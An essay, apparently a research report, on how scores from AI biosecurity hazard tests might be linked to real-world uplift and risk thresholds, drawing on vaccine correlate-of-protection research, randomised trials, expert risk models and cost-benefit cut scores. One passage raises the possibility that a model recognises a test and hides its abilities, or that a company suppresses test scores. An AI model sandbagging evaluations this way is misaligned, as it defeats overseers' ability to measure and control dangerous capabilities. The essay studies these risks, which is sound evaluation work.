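Four of the six researchers worked for the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur, which would benefit from a way to predict efficacy without large trials. But the researchers are open about the weaknesses of their data: the studies spanned decades, the test changed over that time, and most published results gave titres only in broad bands.

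### Antibody levels and COVID-19 vaccine efficacy

The Moderna trial had a placebo group, so Gilbert and colleagues could estimate vaccine efficacy (the percentage by which vaccination reduces the risk of illness) at each antibody level. They compared the 36 vaccinated people who fell ill with 1,005 who did not, and estimated the risk of illness at each level over about 100 days.

| Neutralising titre | Risk of COVID-19 | Vaccine efficacy | 95% interval |
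|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | 3.0% | 51% | −51% to 83% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 78% | 54% to 89% |
| 100 | 0.56% | 91% | 87% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 96% | 94% to 98% |

As with influenza, risk fell steadily as antibody levels rose, and no cut-off sharply divided the safe from the unsafe. The uncertainty is greatest at the lowest levels because fewer than 2% of vaccinated people had undetectable antibodies. The groups separated cleanly, which would be a good result in a known-groups check, but this left almost nobody in the range where a threshold might lie.

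Nobody assigned the antibody levels at random, so part of the curve may reflect other differences between people. People whose immune systems respond strongly to a vaccine may have more antibodies and also better defences of other kinds. Gilbert and colleagues tested how much such a hidden factor could matter. Under their assumptions, efficacy still rose with the titre, but only from 90% at undetectable levels to 96% at 1,000.

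They took this as support for the link, and it does support its direction. The effect on a threshold would be much larger. For a target of 80% efficacy, the first curve would put the threshold a little above a titre of 10, but on the second curve even people with undetectable antibodies would exceed the target.

### Why a threshold does not transfer easily

The 1:40 threshold came from studies of healthy adults, and researchers who looked for it in other age groups got conflicting results. *Immunogenicity of AS03-adjuvanted and non-adjuvanted trivalent inactivated influenza vaccines in elderly adults* reports that children under about six needed a titre of 1:110 for 50% protection against H3N2 influenza and 1:330 for 80%. *Single radial haemolysis compared to haemagglutinin inhibition and microneutralization* puts the titre for 50% protection at ages 3 to 15 above 1:640, but its sample was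 small and the result was not statistically significant. Krammer and colleagues warn that 1:40 does not necessarily predict protection in older people.

But a randomised trial of 773 children aged 6 to 17 gave results close to the adult convention. *Estimation of the association between antibody titers and protection against confirmed influenza* reports that a titre of 1:40 was associated with 48% protection against an H1N1 strain and 55% against a type B strain. The two high estimates were both for H3N2, so the type of virus may explain the disagreement as well as age does. Small numbers of cases make it hard to tell. *A method to estimate probability of disease and vaccine efficacy* draws one curve from the antibody results of 777 young children, only 22 of whom fell ill.

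Differences between laboratories are another source of disagreement. The European Medicines Agency's *Report from scientific workshop on serology assays and correlates of protection* (2010) warned that one laboratory's results for a trial could meet the licensing criteria while another's failed them. The problem was worse for COVID-19. Khoury, Schlub and colleagues (2023) note in *Correlates of Protection, Thresholds of Protection, and Immunobridging* that different tests of the same reference plasma gave average titres from 120 to more than 12,000. Converting the results to international units still left differences of up to 50-fold. Anthropic saw a mild version of the same problem when VCT scores changed slightly after it updated its software.

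As a result, the published COVID-19 thresholds looked incompatible. An earlier comparison of seven vaccines and people who had recovered from infection put 50% protection at about 54 international units per millilitre, while studies of individual vaccines put 70% protection at between 4 and 33. Higher protection should need more antibody, but these figures implied it needed less. Khoury and colleagues resolved most of the conflict by assuming that people who had received the same vaccine had the same average titre in each study, and rescaling the results to match. The curves relating antibody level to protection then agreed closely wherever the studies had enough data, even though the thresholds had differed between laboratories.

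For this reason, regulators may compare a new vaccine directly with an established one. Khoury and colleagues calculate that a vaccine producing at least 0.44 times the average titre that Moderna's produces would very probably be more than 80% effective against the original virus. This threshold is relative, like Reflection AI's rule for Beam, but it has the advantage that a large trial had already measured how well the reference vaccine worked.

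The threshold also depends on which harm people want to prevent. *Predicting vaccine effectiveness against severe COVID-19 over time and against variants* estimates the titre for 50% protection against severe disease at roughly 8 units, about 6.5 times lower than the 54 units for the same protection against symptomatic infection.

These figures are of little use for judging one person's protection. Khoury and colleagues estimate that, because the tests are imprecise, someone who measures exactly at the 50% titre could have anywhere from 15% to 85% protection. They write that a protective threshold for individuals is hard to identify partly because "no such threshold exists".

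In a 2014 draft guideline, the European Medicines Agency acknowledged that it lacked clear evidence for correlates of protection against influenza, and its later guidance dropped the traditional criteria. The old threshold is still in use, however, and *Early lymph node T follicular helper cell signalling hub*, a 2025 study of influenza vaccination, counts a titre of 40 or more as protection.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

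Vaccine researchers could roughly locate these thresholds because they could see who fell ill. Hobson could expose volunteers because the virus was weakened, and influenza returns every year, so researchers can also observe natural infections. They can also discover mistakes, since, as Gilbert and colleagues point out, regulators who provisionally approve a vaccine based on antibody levels require later studies to check that it benefits patients. AI evaluators can't observe the attacks they worry about, and even a laboratory trial like Active Site's is only a stand-in for an attack.

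Vaccine researchers also had many people spread across the whole range of the marker. Each of Hobson's 1,032 volunteers had their own titre and outcome, so each gave a separate observation along the curve, whereas the 77 people with AI in Active Site's trial together gave only one point.

The seven-vaccine comparison is a closer parallel, because each vaccine supplied one average titre and one measured efficacy, just as each AI model would supply one score and one measured uplift. It worked because the vaccines' average titres differed by up to 20-fold and each efficacy figure came from a large trial. A similar comparison for AI would need separate trials of several models, including weak ones that companies have little reason to test.

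Vaccine researchers also state their target, usually 50%, 70% or 80% protection, so anyone can see how they derived the threshold. Anthropic tried to state such a target for uplift with its limit of 2.8 times.

Viruses change, just as AI evaluators face a new model every few months, but vaccine researchers can measure antibodies against a new variant directly. In a household study of two Omicron variants, 194 of 345 people caught the virus, and *Variant-specific antibody correlates of protection against SARS-CoV-2 Omicron symptomatic and overall infections* reports that antibodies measured against the variant itself still predicted protection. Khoury and colleagues likewise found that the seven-vaccine curve still predicted protection against new variants once they had adjusted for how much less effectively the antibodies neutralised them.

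Nobody has shown that a given score on a hazard test corresponds to the same uplift across model generations. SecureBio describes a case where a large trial finds an effect two months before a new generation comes out, and hopes that cheap tests could then replace a repeat of the trial. It calls such tests "correlates of uplift", a phrase borrowed from vaccine research.

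## What evidence would turn a score into a risk threshold

A correlate of uplift would let evaluators judge a new model cheaply, but only after somebody has measured uplift and decided how much of it is too much. Getting from a ranking of test scores to a harm threshold takes six steps:

1. Name the actor, the task, the comparison condition and the size of uplift that matters.
2. Run trials with several models spread across the range of scores.
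3. Trace participants' failures to particular test items, so that evaluators can judge later models without a new trial.
4. Check whether the curve holds for other kinds of attacker.
5. Estimate the steps that nobody can test.
6. Decide, by weighing the added risk against the cost of safeguards.

Researchers have done some work on every step, but nobody appears to have joined them up for a single hazard test.

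### Naming the actor, the task and the comparison

A company can take this step in writing before it runs any test, so it needs the fewest resources of the six. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, gives an unusually exact definition. (Righetti was also a senior author of the Active Site trial.) The report considers an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, caused by one to five attackers whom no state or terrorist organisation directs. The result would cause concern if, in a randomised trial, AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to recreate a virus of a stated complexity, and a panel of experts also rated AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. A trial could clearly meet or miss that definition, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a model gives "significant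 help".

Vague definitions can make experts' risk estimates harder to compare. In the cybersecurity workshop described earlier, Murray and colleagues gave experts a fairly detailed scenario, but the experts still asked how well the target was defended, how skilled the criminals were at using AI and how long they had. Some assumed that a model which "can solve" a puzzle does so every time, while others assumed it had done so once. Their estimates may therefore have differed partly because they interpreted the question differently.

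The comparison condition matters just as much, because a new model can add a lot compared with the internet and very little compared with the best existing model. A company that hasn't chosen the comparison in advance can report whichever figure suits it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A trial plan should therefore say what the researchers will conclude if people with the model do worse, as they did in the medical trial.

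McCaslin and colleagues turned much of this into reporting rules in the STREAM standard, and revised its 28 criteria after comments from 23 experts. To get full marks, a company has to name the type of actor and the route to misuse, give the scores that would count for or against a dangerous capability, and say whether it chose those scores before running the test. It also has to say what results would have changed its conclusion. In one sample passage, an imaginary company sends two government institutes a list of five warning signs before testing, including a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. Any three of the signs would raise the model's risk rating.

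STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could score full marks with a poor test if it described the test honestly. Companies already publish definitions of the actor, but they mostly lack a stated size of uplift with a derivation that outsiders can check, which Anthropic's limits for its planning trial also lacked.

### Trials across the score range

Suppose researchers compare how often novices complete a laboratory task with a model or with the internet alone, and decide that a doubling of the success rate would matter. They randomly assign 400 novices to four groups of 100. One group has no model, and each of the others has a model with a different score on a hazard test.

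| Group | Model's test score | People who complete the task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| Model X | 20% | 6% | 3% to 12% |
| Model Y | 45% | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| Model Z | 70% | 20% | 13% to 29% |

Success doubles when it reaches 10%, which happens somewhere between Models Y and Z. If success rises in a straight line between them, the score is

45 + 25 × (10 − 8) / (20 − 8) ≈ 49%

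A ranking cannot supply a doubling point, but this estimate is far less precise than it looks. If the true success rates were exactly those in the table and the researchers repeated the whole trial many times, about a quarter of the repeats would put the doubling point at or below a score of 20% by chance. In about 4%, no model would double the success rate at all. A 95% interval therefore covers the whole range of scores that the researchers tested.

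The control group is the weak point, because doubling its success rate also doubles any error in it. Five of the 100 people without a model succeeded. If three had, the target would have been 6% instead of 10%, and Model X would already have reached it. Defining the target as 5 extra percentage points gives the same estimate of 49%, but cuts the chance of an estimate at or below 20% from about 25% to about 14%. Larger groups also help, but with 1,000 people in each, the interval for the doubling point would still run from roughly 33% to 56%.

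The straight line is also an assumption. Success might stay at 8% until a score of 65% and then jump, and the table would look the same. Testing a fourth model that scores about 57% would help distinguish these two patterns, but testing more people with Models Y and Z would not.

Estimating how uplift changes with score requires testing weak models as well as strong ones, which makes the pace of releases less of a problem. A trial of only the newest model starts to go out of date when a better one appears. A 2027 trial of models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 would still show the relationship, provided the companies kept the older models available without their safeguards.

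Anthropic's small planning trials with successive models have come closest to this design so far. Larger samples would not remove every difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting on an expert meeting held that January, attributes part of the problem to biology. Results vary between places and conditions, and much laboratory skill is tacit, so a baseline from one laboratory may not hold in another.

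### From failures in the laboratory to test items

Such a trial is too expensive to repeat for every release, so SecureBio proposes making each trial's results useful for longer. Researchers would record how participants used the models and where they went wrong. For each common failure, they would look for a test item that measures the same skill, and write one if none existed. They would then check whether the items separate models in the same way as the trial did. If one model helped people avoid a common mistake and another didn't, their scores should differ.

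The cloning task in Active Site's trial shows how the calculation might go. In the AI group of 77, 31 people used a plan that could not have worked, while 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded. Suppose that researchers replay to a newer model the requests that led to the bad plans, and that it gives sound advice half the time. Then

extra successes = 31 × 0.5 × 0.41 ≈ 6

and the AI group's success rate rises from 16% to about 24%. The internet group's rate was 18%, so the estimated uplift goes from slightly below zero to 5 or 6 points. The set of replayed requests would be a candidate correlate of uplift, which a company could run on a new model in an afternoon.

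Every term in this calculation could be wrong. The 41% is probably too high, and a participant who gets better advice might ask different questions afterwards. One reader of SecureBio's essay suggested a similar exercise with the trial's records but warned that it would require many assumptions and was unlikely to give a clear answer. The researchers who reanalysed the cloning task did not turn their findings about 2026 models into a predicted success rate.

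The best check would be to publish the prediction before running the next trial. A trial of the same size would have a margin of error of about 10 points either side of a 24% success rate, so one correct prediction would be weak support. Several correct predictions in a row, for models with quite different scores, would be much stronger support.

Researchers can also check a test item against laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) did this for a task in which an AI agent writes the instructions for a laboratory robot. A person loaded a model's scripts onto a real robot and passed back any error messages, but did not otherwise correct the scripts. All three attempts produced the intended result, a higher success rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always check its work in simulation, whereas the real procedure made it keep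 fixing errors until the script ran. The automatic score therefore understated what the model could do with a little help, although three successes in three attempts are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

Liu and colleagues also recommend that test tasks match separate steps on a path to harm, so that the scores together give information about the whole path. This would make it much easier to connect a failure in a trial to a test item than it is with an exam that isn't organized by these steps and consists of whatever questions experts found difficult.

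A correlate can also stop working because people rely on it. SecureBio warns that once test results decide which safeguards a company must adopt, the company has a reason to care about the score in itself. It could hold down a model's performance on the test while the underlying ability kept growing. A model might also recognise the test and hide what it can do. Vaccine research has no real counterpart to this problem, because antibodies don't respond to incentives. Private test items and outside evaluators would reduce the problem.

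Tests also become too easy as models improve. SecureBio's solution is to run the old test and its harder successor on the same few models, so that researchers can convert a threshold from one scale to the other. This works only if both tests measure the same ability. Another reader of the essay thinks much of this effort may be unnecessary, because if one model has shown uplift, its more capable successors presumably provide it too, and the remaining question is whether the safeguards hold. That is reasonable for successors from the same company, but it doesn't help with lower-scoring models, where the threshold has to be found.

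### Other attackers, other curves

A curve based on novices may be badly wrong for other people. Righetti estimated separate success rates for three kinds of people, first with current tools and then with an AI that could coach them through laboratory work.

| Type of person | Number in the world | Could recreate a virus without such AI | With it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
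| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 10 points |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and the 11% is a scenario Righetti set up to study. But they show why one score can't mark a single threshold. If the tolerance is 5 points for everybody, the same model is past the harm threshold for the first two groups and short of it for the third. Measuring uplift as a ratio changes the comparison, because the PhDs' success rate only doubles while the other groups' rates rise about tenfold. The size of each group and the share of its members who would ever attempt an attack also matter.

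*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that insiders, who already work in a suitable laboratory, can bypass identity checks, authorisation and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective. Insiders also start further along the chain of stages. In the earlier example of a two-stage attack, a model raised a novice's chance of success from 0.2% to 0.8%. Suppose that a laboratory technician starts with a 60% chance at the information stage and 50% at the hands-on stage. If the same model raises the chance at the information stage to 80%, the technician's overall chance goes from 30% to 40%. That is an increase of only a third, while the novice's chance quadruples, but the technician gains 10 percentage points and the novice gains 0.6.

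The review also distinguishes experts in a neighbouring field, who may use AI to work in one they don't know, from experts in the field itself, who mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A trial that measures only whether people finish the task would miss a gain in speed.

Some trials have already included more than one kind of user. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) lists an OpenAI study with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, and a RAND exercise in which 45 people with varied expertise planned imaginary attacks in teams. Neither found a statistically significant gain from AI over the internet. Both used older models and judged written work, so they provide little evidence about how current models would help a trained team in a laboratory. Extending the hypothetical trial above to graduates and technicians would triple its size. Researchers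 cannot run it with real insiders or conspirators, so they have to rely on people with similar skills who don't intend harm.

### Estimating what nobody can test

Even a perfect set of laboratory trials would not show how many people would attempt an attack, how many the police would stop or how far a disease would spread. Risk models fill these gaps with historical data where it exists and with expert elicitation where it doesn't. In expert elicitation, specialists usually make estimates separately, read one another's reasons and revise their figures, which the researchers then combine.

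*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general procedure that breaks a scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per success. Experts estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, then for attackers using models that reach given scores on a chosen test. Thousands of random combinations drawn from the experts' ranges produce a distribution of harm. The aim is a claim of the form "a model that scores above X will probably cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year".

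One advantage of a risk model is that its predictions can be proved wrong. If it predicts that damage will rise tenfold and damage doesn't rise, somebody can find the faulty estimate. Murray and colleagues argue that company frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of risk, rather than for risk itself. They point to aviation, where American rules require the worst kind of failure to happen less than once per billion flight hours.

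The procedure has had a limited trial in cybersecurity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to several scenarios, but suitable experts were scarce, so human experts estimated uplift in only one, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Language models took the place of the expert panel in the others. The human and model estimates looked similar for the ransomware scenario, the only one where the researchers could compare them. That is encouraging, but most of the estimates of AI risk still come from AI models.

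For biology, Righetti converted a trial result into an expected number of deaths. The model multiplies six quantities, including how many people have the resources, how many could do the laboratory work, how many would try and how likely a release is to become an epidemic. If AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of graduates who could recreate the virus and also helps attackers plan, Righetti estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion.

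Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that people without a PhD are also twice as likely to attempt the work when it becomes easier. A randomised trial can't detect such a change, because the researchers tell everyone to try.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates. Their median probabilities were a little lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Although the medians were similar, individuals disagreed widely, and some of their ranges did not overlap. The uncertainty also grew at every stage, with the reviewers' typical range covering a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for the deaths.

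Other forecasters have linked test scores to risk without a trial in between. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

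When Parry and colleagues asked their own panel to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which half of the novices with AI completed the core sequence, the median risk estimate was only 1.3%. It seems odd that the earlier panel found a written test result about as alarming, though the comparison is loose because the panels and questions differed. One explanation is that the earlier panel made its forecasts before anyone had seen a large laboratory trial, while Parry's panel had just seen novices do much worse than expected. If so, experts who map scores to risk without trial data are likely to set the threshold too low.

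STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, includes an invented example that a hurried reader could mistake for a real result. In it, eight biosecurity experts agree, after three rounds of discussion, that a score of 45% to 65% on a test is moderately concerning and that a score above 65% is highly concerning. The example shows companies how to report such a panel if they hold one. A real panel would also need something better than test questions to base its numbers on. After their workshop split into two camps, Murray and colleagues concluded that writing more puzzles would not help, and recommended tests closer to the real work, such as uplift studies.

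The historical record is only a loose check on any of these figures. Nobody is known to have caused an epidemic by the route that Righetti describes. Fifty years without such an event would rule out only annual probabilities above about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Righetti's estimates with and without AI are both far below that.

### Deciding

Once a company or regulator has an estimate of added risk, it still has to choose. The simplest rule is to restrict a model when

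ΔP(s) × L > C

where ΔP(s) is the extra annual probability of a catastrophe from a model that scores s, L is the loss that safeguards would avert, and C is what the safeguards cost each year in blocked research, staff and lost sales. The precautionary inequality for Opus 4 had the same form, but it took the position of the threshold as unknown. Here the rule itself sets the threshold, at the lowest score for which the left side exceeds the right.

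The invented trial provides most of the inputs for the calculation. The rest come from the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected, which imply about 0.02 percentage points of extra annual risk for each point of uplift, assuming a linear relation. If that relation is right, and safeguards cost $1 billion a year and remove all of the added risk, the cut score depends on the size of the loss.

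| Assumed loss | Extra annual probability that justifies safeguards | Uplift that produces it | Cut score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | 0.25% | 12.5 points | 65% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 5 points | 49% |
| $4 trillion | 0.025% | 1.25 points | 23% |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | 0.5 points | Below 20% |

Raising the assumed loss tenfold, from $400 billion to $4 trillion, lowers the cut score from 65% to 23%, so the company would restrict Models Y and Z instead of only Model Z. The test, the models and the trial are the same in each row. The expert average on the VCT, 22.1%, is close to the cut score in the third row only by coincidence, because the calculation used no data about experts.

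Righetti's figures imply a loss of roughly $12 trillion per epidemic ($100 billion a year divided by 0.85 percentage points of extra probability). On the invented curve, that would put the cut score below every model in the trial. This would mean that half a point of uplift is enough to matter and is too small for a trial with 100 people in each group to measure, not that all the models are dangerous.

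Only the ratio of C to L affects the answer, so cheaper safeguards lower the cut score just as a larger loss does. Righetti recommends narrow measures for this reason, such as filtering dangerous requests, removing some material from training data and giving certain users controlled access. Righetti argues that tens of thousands of expected deaths a year justify action but not overreaction, much as governments required seat belts instead of banning cars. A filter that costs $100 million a year and removes most of the added risk would be worth having at scores where a $1 billion restriction would not.

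A decision can also be based on something other than expected loss. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that rare disasters can dominate an average, and that some decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds a given amount. A regulator could cap that chance directly, as aviation rules do, without putting a price on safeguards. The cap, like any pass mark, would still be a judgement about how much risk is too much, and the corresponding score would still depend on the curve.

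Nobody knows the loss to within a factor of ten, hence the spread in the table, but the calculation still shows which decisions don't depend on a more precise estimate. Model Z adds 15 points of uplift, or 0.3 percentage points of annual risk, so restricting it is right for any loss above about $330 billion. Someone who wants to release it without safeguards has to argue that a major epidemic would cost less than that, or that the trial or the forecasters were wrong. Those questions are more useful to debate than whether a model has beaten the average virologist.

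### The objection that this takes too long and costs too much

Companies release new models faster than anyone can run laboratory trials. SecureBio agrees that nobody will run a trial for every model, or even every generation, and says researchers might manage one a year. By its estimate, a trial large enough to be informative costs millions of dollars, while developing a written test costs tens to hundreds of thousands. Running the test on another model costs a fraction of that.

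SecureBio ranks evidence from least to most conclusive: theoretical arguments, tests of models, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses. Even an actual attack might leave doubt about whether the attacker needed AI. SecureBio compares tests of models to the laboratory studies that drug companies do before clinical trials, which are less valid than a trial but cheap enough to repeat. On this view, people who dismiss tests altogether are asking for evidence that the field can't produce as fast as it moves, and waiting for that evidence also has drawbacks.

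This is a convincing case for running the tests but a weaker one for treating their scores as thresholds, since SecureBio itself says trials would anchor a cheaper system of monitoring. In the meantime, SecureBio recommends using tests to rule out danger, but warns that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is much worse than wrongly suspecting a safe one. This favours a low cut score until trials can justify a higher one.

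Trials also look less expensive next to the decisions that depend on them. At Active Site's cost per person, the invented trial with 400 people would cost about $5 million, and a version with 1,000 in each group about $50 million. If safeguards cost $1 billion a year, either trial would be a modest price for learning where they are needed. Skilled staff and time are harder to find than money, and correlates of uplift would save both.

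### The case against mandating weak tests

Peppin and colleagues, who included academics and staff at the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, are much more sceptical. Their December 2024 review examined four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. One had no group without AI. The other three compared models with the internet, and none of them clearly showed a significant gain. Three of the four studies involved the same contractor. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk and that the evidence did not justify the level of popular concern.

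They write that it would be irresponsible to dismiss future danger, but they criticize the methods used to assess it. They want researchers to study the whole chain from intention to release, including materials, skills and facilities, and to build more precise accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm. They warn policymakers against "relying on or mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor".

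Later evidence has weakened one part of Peppin and colleagues' argument more than the other. Their claim that models add little beyond the internet no longer holds for work on a computer, given the gains that Zhang and colleagues measured. Most of the studies they relied on were also too small to rule out a gain. Their warning about the rest of the chain has held up better. In Active Site's trial, models that beat expert virologists on paper gave no significant advantage in the laboratory, the gap they said researchers were ignoring.

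In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio takes nearly the opposite position on policy. It asks the US government to require independent biological testing of any model the government buys or deploys, and to offer liability protection to developers who submit their models and address the risks that testing identifies. Companies now often decide for themselves what outside testers may examine, and nothing obliges them to act on the results.

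The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a law can require a company to run a test without requiring anyone to treat a particular score as dangerous. Mandatory independent testing would produce the scores, records and access needed for the second and third steps, and it would be useful even if every existing test predicted uplift poorly. Peppin and colleagues' objection applies fully to a law that sets a score at which a company must withhold a model. Legislators have no trial data for choosing that score, and on the invented curve a tenfold disagreement about the size of the loss would move it by more than 40 points.
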